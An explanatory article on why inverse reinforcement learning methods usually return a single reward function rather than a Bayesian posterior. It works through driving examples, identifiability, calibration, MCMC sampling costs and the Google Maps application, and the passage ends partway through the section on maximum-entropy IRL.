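# Why inverse reinforcement learning usually returns one reward function instead of a Bayesian posterior, and what that does to uncertainty estimates

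## What does it mean to infer someone's preferences in a Bayesian way?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour, such as a pilot's movements on the controls or the routes a taxi driver takes. It represents those preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem under this name in 1998, although control theorists had worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early and well-known success, a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's recorded flying.

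People's behaviour rarely shows exactly what they want. A person who drives the same road to work every day may love that road or merely dislike the others. Bayesian IRL therefore starts with a probability distribution over many possible reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes behaviour. The updated distribution is called the posterior. However, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the research that applied IRL to heavy traffic and Google Maps generally learns only a point estimate, a single reward function with no measure of its uncertainty.

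### Planning, and planning in reverse

Like reinforcement learning, IRL usually models the world as a Markov decision process. A state is a situation the person can be in, and an action is something the person can do there. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and sometimes on chance. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

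Rewards are immediate, but sensible choices look further ahead, so the theory needs one more quantity. The Q-value of an action is the expected total future reward of taking it in a given state and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Suppose taking a road gives a reward of 1, but half the time it leads into a traffic jam with a reward of −1, and all other rewards are zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of taking that road is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

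Planning derives behaviour from a reward function by computing the Q-values and taking the action with the highest one. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour, and many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that assigns zero to everything, because every policy is optimal under it.

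Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less trivial example. An expert moves among four states and keeps returning to one of them. The expert's preferred action there leads back to the same state 40% of the time and to each of two other states 30% of the time. The expert may value the state itself or either of the other two. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that a typical problem provides too little information to determine a single answer, and that a probability distribution is the right way to represent the remaining uncertainty.

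### Prior, likelihood, posterior

One of the two parts of Ramachandran and Amir's model is the prior $P(R)$, which represents beliefs about the reward function before seeing any behaviour. They suggest a uniform prior for someone with no information, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior where most states probably have negligible rewards. For planning problems with a few goal states, they suggest a Beta distribution that puts most of its weight on high and low rewards. For adventure games, they built a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, reasoning that a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

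The likelihood connects rewards to behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. The expert may still make mistakes, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. This is the Boltzmann model, and in its modern notation the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

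The sum runs over the actions available in that state. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost never errs. Most papers assume a value for $\beta$, but *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) puts a prior on it as well and infers it along with the rewards.

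Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator only as a normalising constant, and later papers spell out the sum. The sum must be included because it depends on the reward function. Adding 10 to the reward of every option changes no choice probability, but with $\beta = 1$ it would multiply the product of the numerators for four one-step choices by $e^{40}$.

Because the policy does not change over time, the probability of a whole record $D$ of states and actions is the product of the separate choice probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

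$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)}{\sum_{R'} P(R')\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R')}$$

When rewards vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum in the denominator. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the environment's transition probabilities drop out of the formula because they are the same whatever the person wants. Outside toy problems, nobody can evaluate the denominator exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior instead.

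Bayes' rule works with any model of how people choose, not only the Boltzmann model, and different models can give different posteriors from the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a model that allows for people who give in to temptation when it is close by. In one example, a simulated diner ate at a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and at a vegetarian café in the other. The posterior gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

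### Three fast trips and one scenic one

A person drives to the same town four times, taking the fast road three times and the scenic road once. Each trip is a single decision with nothing after it, so a road's Q-value is just its reward. Under hypothesis A, the fast road has a reward of 1 and the scenic road 0. Hypothesis B swaps these rewards. We assume that $\beta = 1$ and that A and B are initially equally probable.

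Under A, the person takes the fast road with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 73%, on any given trip. Under B, the probability is about 27%. The four trips together have probability $e^3/(e+1)^4$ under A, roughly 0.105, and $e/(e+1)^4$ under B, roughly 0.014. The denominators are equal here, so they cancel and the likelihood ratio is $e^2$, about 7.4. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 7.4/8.4, about 88%, and that of B is about 12%.

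The maximum-likelihood estimate, the hypothesis under which the observed choices are most probable, is A. It would also be A after forty trips in the same proportions, thirty fast and ten scenic, but the posterior would then favor A much more strongly. Each fast trip multiplies the odds on A by $e$ and each scenic trip divides them by $e$, so the longer record gives odds of $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion to one.

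### The ferry

We can extend the example with a ferry to the same town that has never run on a day when this person travelled. Hypothesis A then splits into two versions that agree about the roads. In the first, the ferry is worth 2, so the person would prefer it to either road. In the second, it is worth −1, so the person would prefer either road to the ferry.

Every trip so far has offered two roads and no ferry, so the ferry's value doesn't appear in the Boltzmann formula for any of them. Both versions therefore give each road trip exactly the same probability, and their likelihood ratio stays at 1. Odds that began at 50:50 would still be 50:50 after four million such trips. A single trip with the ferry available would change them. If the person took the ferry, the odds would move by a factor of $e^2$ towards the ferry-lover, as much as the four road trips moved the odds between A and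 B. If the person drove, they would move by a factor of $e$ the other way.

Paul Gustafson (2020) states the general result in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*. He divides a model's unknowns into a part $\phi$ that determines the distribution of the data and a part $\lambda$ that does not affect that distribution once $\phi$ is fixed. For any dataset, the posterior for $\lambda$ given $\phi$ then equals the prior for $\lambda$ given $\phi$. His example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 52 positive tests, 699 negative and 36 missing. If an investigator assumes nothing about why results are missing and puts a flat prior on the share of positives among them, the distribution of that share is still flat after the survey, and would be after a survey of millions. The investigator can remove the uncertainty by assuming that missing results resemble the observed ones, but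 cannot check that assumption with the survey data.

The condition "given $\phi$" matters for preferences because a sensible prior often links one taste to another. Suppose 20% of type A people and 80% of type B people like the ferry. Before any trips, the chance that our driver likes it is 50%. After the four trips, it is about 27%, because the driver is probably type A. If we were certain the driver was type A, the chance would be 20%, and more driving would not change it, because the trips are evidence about the ferry only through the driver's type.

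So there are two reasons to be unsure what this person wants. The doubt between A and B comes from having only four trips, and more trips of the same sort would clear it up. The doubt about the ferry would remain however many such trips we saw. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data of the given kind would not single out one reward function. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) give the same two reasons for distrusting a point estimate, namely that demonstrations are limited and that no number of them can separate some rewards.

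Both doubts are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The randomness in the choices themselves is often called aleatoric uncertainty. Even someone who knew for certain that A was true could predict only that the person will take the fast road tomorrow with probability 73%. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models with uncertainty estimates, makes the same distinction for models trained on human comparisons. It treats the noise as part of the choice model and any uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic.

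The ferry example conflicts with the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that the definition fails. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the bit, but one observation from the second reveals it. Young therefore defines reducibility relative to a way of collecting data, and separates uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different source would reduce. Young also covers the case where a small fraction of the data comes from the informative region. The amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction, so if the ferry ran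 one day in a thousand, an observer would need on the order of a thousand trips to learn much about it.

Some ambiguity in a reward function is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call ambiguity representational when two reward functions lead an optimal agent to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in units and starting point. The ferry is a case of what they call experimental unidentifiability, in which two reward functions fit behaviour in the environments seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They show that an observer who is free to design the environments can eliminate experimental unidentifiability with a small number of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach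 a compatible result for agents whose choices are partly random. Perfect knowledge of behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward, but knowledge of behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines it up to a constant.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards that fit the data equally well the feasible set, and treat its members as equally plausible. A posterior instead weights them by the prior. This helps if the prior reflects real knowledge about ferries, but it can mislead if someone chose the prior for convenience, because no amount of data will correct those weights.

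### Summaries of a posterior

Considering only A and B is crude, so suppose instead that the gap between the two rewards, fast minus scenic, can take any value, with $\beta = 1$ as before. Under the prior, every long-run share of fast trips between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so the gap has a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero. The ferry's reward, measured against the scenic road, has the same prior, independent of the gap. The posterior then has an exact form, and its usual summaries are easy to compute.

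| Trips seen | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval, fast minus scenic | 90% credible interval, ferry minus scenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | −2.94 to 2.94 | −2.94 to 2.94 |
| 3 fast, 1 scenic | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.83 | −0.65 to 2.49 | −2.94 to 2.94 |
| 30 fast, 10 scenic | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.50 to 1.67 | −2.94 to 2.94 |

The three columns after the first are all point estimates. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density, and the posterior mean is the average of all candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probability. Which to report depends on how errors are penalised. Ramachandran and Amir recall the standard results that the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. They also warn that posteriors in IRL typically have several peaks, so the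 highest one may represent the whole distribution poorly. The MAP estimate also depends on the scale. After four trips, the posterior over the gap peaks at 0.69, which implies 67% fast trips, but the same posterior expressed over the share of fast trips peaks at 75%.

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability under the posterior. After four trips, the 90% interval for the gap still includes zero and some negative values, so the person may actually prefer the scenic road, but after forty trips the interval excludes those values. The point estimates don't show this difference, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.10 in both cases.

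### Calibrated about what?

Intervals are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that a method's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, explain why exact Bayesian intervals have this property and how to test whether approximate ones do. The test draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the interval and checks whether the true value lies inside, then repeats this many times. If the computation is exact, the intervals contain the true value at the stated rate by construction. In one experiment, they deliberately made a correct posterior three times too narrow. The test detected the error, and the correction they derived from it widened the 90% intervals by a factor of 2.98, after which they contained the true value 89.6% of the time.

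In the road example, if a large number of drivers, half type A and half type B, each make four trips, 88% of those with three fast trips and one scenic trip will be type A. This is exactly the probability the posterior gives. A system that treats the maximum-likelihood answer as known is wrong about the other 12%, and its output doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

This guarantee holds on average over the prior, and only if the prior and the choice model are both right. If nine drivers in ten were type B, only about 45% of those with the 3–1 record would be type A, but the posterior probability of type A computed from equal prior odds would still be 88%.

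Calibration is easy to achieve for the ferry and tells us little. The interval from −2.94 to 2.94 is perfectly calibrated if the prior is right, because it comes directly from the prior. Calibrated intervals can be very wide, and they should be wide when the data carry no information.

A method can predict choices at the right rates even if its intervals for the reward don't contain the true reward. For drivers with the 3–1 record, the posterior over A and B predicts a fast fifth trip with probability 68%, and the point estimate A predicts 73%. The predictions differ only slightly, although the point estimate replaces an 88% belief in A with certainty. A system that is sure the ferry is worth −1 can predict road trips with perfect calibration for years, and no check on those predictions will reveal that it has no basis for that value. The unsupported value can lead to a bad plan if someone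 uses the system's reward function to plan a journey on a day when the ferry runs.

For this reason, the 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues scores uncertainty about rewards and about choice probabilities separately. They generated 100 small grid worlds with known rewards, gave each method five short demonstrations per world, and counted how often its 90% intervals contained the true rewards and how often they contained the expert's true choice probabilities. Sampling from the exact posterior gave 89% for rewards and 91% for choice probabilities. AVRIL, an earlier approximate method, gave 52% and 73%.

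## Why is the posterior over reward functions hard to compute?

The road example had two hypotheses and one decision per trip, so a pocket calculator was enough to compute its posterior. Realistic problems have far more candidate reward functions. With 16 states and ten possible reward values for each, there are 10<sup>16</sup> of them, and the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over them all. A computer that evaluated a million candidates a second would need about 300 years to compute that sum.

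### Sampling without the sum

Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the candidates. At each step, the algorithm proposes a reward function near the current one and compares their posterior densities. It always moves if the new density is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the new density divided by the current one. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps spent at each reward function approaches that function's posterior probability.

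The denominator is the same for every reward function, so it cancels when the algorithm takes a ratio. After three fast trips and one scenic one, hypothesis A was 7.4 times as probable as hypothesis B. The algorithm therefore always accepts a move from B to A, and accepts a move from A to B 13.5% of the time. In the long run it spends 88% of its steps at A, which is A's posterior probability, without computing the total over both hypotheses.

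The drawback is that successive points resemble each other. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) explain that a simple sampler's large jumps usually land on improbable reward functions and are rejected, while its small jumps are accepted but barely change the reward function. Researchers therefore count effective samples, the number of independent draws that would give as much information as the correlated ones.

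### Planning inside every step

The ratio still requires the likelihood of each proposed reward function. In the Boltzmann model, this likelihood depends on Q-values, and computing them from a reward function requires solving the planning problem.

Suppose the scenic road now passes through a village, where the driver can either continue to town, for a reward of 0.5, or stop at a lake whose reward we don't know. The scenic road itself has a reward of 0 and the fast road 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the lake's reward is 0.4, the driver would continue to town, and the Q-value of the scenic road is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If the lake's reward is 0.6, the driver would stop there, and the Q-value is 0.54. The probability of choosing the fast road at home drops from 63% to 61%. A trip on the fast road is therefore weak evidence about a lake the driver never visited. In a large road network, changing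 one reward can alter Q-values everywhere the driver could reach it from.

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by remembering the current optimal policy:

1. Choose a random reward function on a grid with spacing δ. Compute its optimal policy π by policy iteration, a standard planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, chosen at random.
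3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the proposed rewards.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π prescribes, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise keep π, which is still optimal.
5. Accept or reject the proposal using the ratio of posterior densities, then return to step 2.

Step 3 is cheap because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards:

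$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R$$

$V^\pi$ lists the value of every state under π, and $T^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities when the person follows π. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits discounted. Raising one reward by δ therefore raises the value of each state by δ times the corresponding entry, and we can compute the new values without planning again.

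With a grid spacing of 0.2 in the village example, a proposal to raise the lake's reward from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves π unchanged because continuing to town is still better. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 triggers step 4, and the new policy stops at the lake. If the record is one trip on the fast road and the prior is flat, the sampler accepts this second proposal with probability 0.613/0.634, about 97%. Ramachandran and Amir expect a new optimal policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration should usually be enough.

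The saving is limited because step 3 still covers every state and action at every step of the walk. Replanning is also rare only when δ is small, and a small δ makes successive samples more similar.

Some recent samplers still plan from scratch for each candidate reward function. The sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) sorts demonstrations from several experts into groups and infers a reward function for each group. Every likelihood evaluation updates all the Q-values 100 times, which makes 40,000 updates per candidate on a grid with 100 states and four actions. The full run took 134 seconds for 20 short demonstrations. In a shorter test, splitting the work across eight processes made the sampler 4.79 times faster, but grouping accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect. Katupilla and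 Lakshminath attribute the drop to how they merged the results and think a different design would fix it.

In environments too large for a table of Q-values, planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that one training run can easily take hours, and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. They consider this the most important obstacle to the original method. New data can require more computation. In the experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the learner chooses which demonstrations to request, the sampler restarted from scratch at every round.

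### How long does the walk have to be?

PolicyWalk has one unknown reward for each state, so it needs more proposals as the number of states grows. If each proposal changes one reward by one grid step, a random walk needs about 100 changes to a given reward to move it ten grid steps from its starting value. With 576 states, only one proposal in 576 changes that reward on average, so the walk needs about 57,600 proposals even if it accepts them all.

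Ramachandran and Amir prove a result that looks more favourable. If the prior is uniform and the maximum reward $R_{max}$ is O(1/N), where N is the number of states, then PolicyWalk comes within error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. Samplers with such guarantees are called rapidly mixing, and proofs of rapid mixing are rare.

The proof relies on a 1993 theorem by Applegate and Kannan about walks on a grid inside a cube. Let the cube have n dimensions and extend from −d to d in each. The theorem needs two facts about the logarithm of the density. It must not be steeper than some number L, and between any two points it must not dip more than some number B below the straight line that joins them. A large B allows deep valleys between separate peaks, where a walk can get stuck. The number of steps is then of order

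$$n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2B} \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

For PolicyWalk, n is N, d is $R_{max}$ and L is of order N. Ramachandran and Amir bound the dip by

$$B = \frac{2\beta N R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where the proof assumes as many observed choices as there are states. When $R_{max}$ is of order 1/N, the two factors of N in B cancel. B stays constant however large the problem is, and the whole expression is of order N² log(1/ε).

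Under the same condition, the posterior density of one reward function can exceed that of another only by a fixed factor, no matter how many states and choices there are, because B is also the full range of the log-likelihood in the proof. With 1,000 states, $R_{max}$ = 1/1,000, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, no two Q-values can differ by more than 0.02. An expert with two available actions then picks the better one at most 50.5% of the time. A thousand choices by such an expert typically shift the odds between the true reward function and one that reverses every preference by a factor of about 1.2, so the posterior is hardly different from the flat prior.

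Ramachandran and Amir argue that the condition "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. But rescaling does change the Boltzmann probabilities, which depend on β times the Q-value. Shrinking the rewards by a factor of N while keeping β fixed describes a person who chooses much more randomly. To describe the original person, β must grow by the same factor, so B grows in proportion to N and the bound grows exponentially. With rewards up to 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor $e^{2B}$ is $e^{400}$ for a problem with ten states.

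The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the posteriors people usually want, where the data are informative. PolicyWalk could still be fast in those cases, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of steps, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

In a world with nine states, Bajgar and colleagues found no significant difference between a million PolicyWalk samples and those from another exact sampler. But PolicyWalk slows down sharply as the number of states grows. It took 0.86 seconds per effective sample with nine states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. At that last rate, a thousand effective samples would take nearly three days. A version that uses gradients to propose better moves cut the 246 seconds to 18, and samplers that avoid the inner planning problem are faster still.

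Those tests increased the number of states and the number of unknowns together. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to separating them. They divided grids of 576 and 1,024 states into square regions and gave each region one unknown weight, so smaller regions meant more unknowns in a grid of the same size. The sampler produced results with up to 256 weights, but it is listed as "n.a." at 576 and 1,024 weights, where all the optimisation methods have results.

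Choi and Kim don't say why those entries are missing, but their timings suggest that computing time was the reason. The sampler needed many more iterations than their own method, which follows the posterior's gradient to a peak, and the difference grew as they added weights. Their method also solves planning problems along the way, and storing earlier policies for reuse, much as PolicyWalk does, made it 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. Planning therefore slows both methods, but the sampler has to do it many more times.

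Ramachandran and Amir reported that their estimates beat those of Ng and Russell's algorithm on problems with up to 1,000 states. Those estimates are averages of the samples, and an average can be useful well before the samples describe the uncertainty correctly. Ramachandran and Amir compared the spread of the samples with the true distribution only in small problems, and the example they show has 16 states.

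### When a denominator does not cancel

Ratios cancel the denominator of Bayes' rule, but the likelihood has its own denominator. In the Boltzmann formula, this is the sum over the available actions, which the sampler must compute for every candidate reward function. The sum is trivial for four actions once the Q-values are known, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the person chooses from an enormous set.

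*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies such a case. An engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises it as written may drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat her function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what she wanted, given the environment she had in mind. That environment contained no lava, so a proxy that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. As with the ferry, the robot should therefore remain unsure about lava.

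They describe the true reward function by weights $w$ on features of the robot's path, such as time spent on grass, and the proxy by weights $\tilde w$. Their model assumes that Alice tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi'}\,d\tilde w'$$

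Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the paths a robot would take in training if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\tilde\phi'$ is the same average for another proxy $\tilde w'$. The integral covers every proxy Alice could have written, and evaluating the integrand at each one requires solving a planning problem. The integral depends on $w$, so it doesn't cancel when we compare two candidates, and dropping it would distort the posterior, as dropping the sum in the Boltzmann formula would. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable.

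Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies, and they found that adding the candidate $w$ itself to the sample helped. The second replaces Alice's choice among proxies with a choice among paths. The robot works out how it would behave in training under her proxy, then runs ordinary IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. β is larger when Alice is better at writing reward functions.

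*Inverse Reward Design* tested its approach in small grid worlds where lava appeared only after training. The robot sampled reward functions from the approximate posterior and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the proxy reward literally, although both did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier that had not been trained on lava.

The tests suggest that the approximation affected the robot's decisions. The robot did better when it used the worst sampled reward function separately at each step than when it used a single worst sample for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that a small set of samples often included one that penalised a given terrain, but rarely one that got every terrain right. They say planning is the bottleneck for larger environments.

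Later methods reduced the planning required, but the posterior remained hard to compute. The paths that a proxy produces don't depend on the true reward function, so the algorithm in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) computes them once for each proxy and reuses them for every candidate reward function. It also asks the designer to choose from a short list, which shortens the sum. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The resulting posterior is also doubly intractable, so the method approximates it with sampled reward functions and a random walk.

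The problem isn't specific to written reward functions. According to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), Bayesian reward learning is doubly intractable whenever a robot has to reason over all possible trajectories and rewards. A person choosing a path of 20 steps, with four possible actions at each, has about a trillion options. Someone comparing two given paths has only two, which is one reason comparisons are much easier to learn from.

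### Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL in the real world computed a single reward function. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used 110 million recorded trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, so that it could recommend similar ones. The model has 200 million states, each a road segment, and its actions are the turns between them. With this many states, the N² in PolicyWalk's theorem would mean 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps, even if we ignore the theorem's restrictive condition and its constants.

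Optimising a single reward function was already hard at this scale, because every update requires planning and each destination creates a slightly different planning problem. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* points out that the map can't be divided into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider all reasonable routes between the start and end of each trip. Barnes and colleagues at Google Research split the world into regions and simplified the model of the traveller. They also compressed the road graph, which made training 2.7 times faster.

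In their model, a driver weighs all routes for the next few road segments and assumes the best route after that. If the driver looks only one segment ahead, this is the Boltzmann model. If the driver looks ahead without limit, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL, a popular alternative that gives every complete route a probability based on its total reward. With a ten-segment lookahead, the model gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues also compared their method with Bayesian IRL, but used Choi and Kim's version, which returns only the MAP estimate.

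The final model has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It reproduced the exact route for 50% of driving trips, up from about 43%. If each posterior sample took as much compute as this training run, a thousand samples would take 1,400 GPU-years. A good sampler might need less because it wouldn't start from scratch for each sample, but it would still have to store 360 billion parameter values.

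A single reward function also suits the way the service works. Barnes and colleagues compute one reward for each road segment in advance, store it in a database and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. They note that IRL methods add constraints or penalties to pick one of the many reward functions that fit the same trips. Their reward includes a separate correction for each road segment, which starts at zero and is slightly penalized for moving away from it. If neither the recorded trips nor the model's simulated routes include a segment, its correction stays at zero. The database still holds one number for that segment, just as it does for a busy road.

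## What do most algorithms return instead of a posterior?

The Google Maps team picked one reward function out of the many that fit its trips, and most other IRL methods also return just one. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) sorts the methods by the extra objective each one adds to select a single reward function.

We can compare the rules using the driver from the earlier sections, who has three fast trips and one scenic trip on record. The ferry has never run on a day they travelled.

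### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's condition for a policy $\pi$ to be optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the rewards. In every state, no action may have a higher Q-value than the one $\pi$ prescribes. The reward functions that satisfy the inequalities fill a whole region, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks one point in it with a linear programme:

$$\max_R \sum_s \Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)\Big] - \lambda\sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)|\le R_{max}$$

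The bracket is the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, so the rule prefers rewards under which any deviation from the expert's action would lose a lot of value. Without the bound $R_{max}$, doubling every reward would double the gap, so there would be no maximum. The last term penalises non-zero rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a larger λ gives a simpler reward function, with non-zero values in fewer states.

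Suppose that the driver had taken the fast road every time and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any λ between 0 and 1, the programme gives the fast road 1 and the scenic road −1. The ferry's reward doesn't appear in any gap, so the penalty alone sets it to 0. This places the ferry between the two roads, although no trip gives any evidence about the ferry. If λ is above 1, all three rewards are 0.

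Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the aim of identifying the reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w\cdot\phi$. A policy's expected total reward is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where the feature counts $\mu(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, sets out the procedure:

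1. Compute the expert's feature counts and those of an arbitrary first policy.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is below a small threshold ε. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the driver example, the two features are a fast trip and a scenic trip, so the expert's counts are 0.75 and 0.25. If the first policy always takes the scenic road, step 2 gives weights of 0.71 and −0.71 with a margin of 1.06, and step 3 adds the policy that always takes the fast road. The driver uses the fast road more often than the first policy and less often than the second, so no weights score the driver above both. The best margin is therefore 0, which requires equal weights on the two roads, possibly both zero. The procedure ends with two policies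 that reproduce the driver's behaviour when mixed three to one, fast to scenic, and a final reward function that gives both roads the same reward.

That is acceptable for Abbeel and Ng's purpose. If a policy's feature counts are within ε of the expert's, its expected reward is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to identify the right weights. However, the guarantee holds only in the environment where the counts match, and nobody knows what the driver's counts would be on a day when the ferry runs.

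Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, returns a reward function with a clearer meaning. It looks for the smallest weights under which each demonstration scores higher than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. Slack variables allow violations of the margin for a penalty, so an imperfect expert doesn't force the weights to zero. With Osa and colleagues' formulation and a margin of 1 between the two roads, the four trips yield weights of 0.5 for the fast road and −0.5 for the scenic one, as do forty trips in the same proportions. The ferry again gets 0, because 0 is the smallest weight in magnitude.

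### Maximum entropy

Margins work well when one reward function is clearly better than the rest, and less well when the expert's behaviour is variable. Matching feature counts doesn't settle the behaviour either, because many policies can have the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), resolved this with a principle from statistical physics. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the expert's feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the counts. The problem is

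$$\max_p\; -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \bar\phi_E,\qquad \sum_\tau p(\tau)=1$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$ its total features and $\bar\phi_E$ the expert's average. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

$$p(\tau\mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'} e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau')}$$

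The weights $w$ are Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint on the counts, and they act as the reward. A trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is simple:

$$\nabla_w \ell = \bar\phi_E - \sum_\tau p(\tau\mid w)\,\phi(\tau)$$

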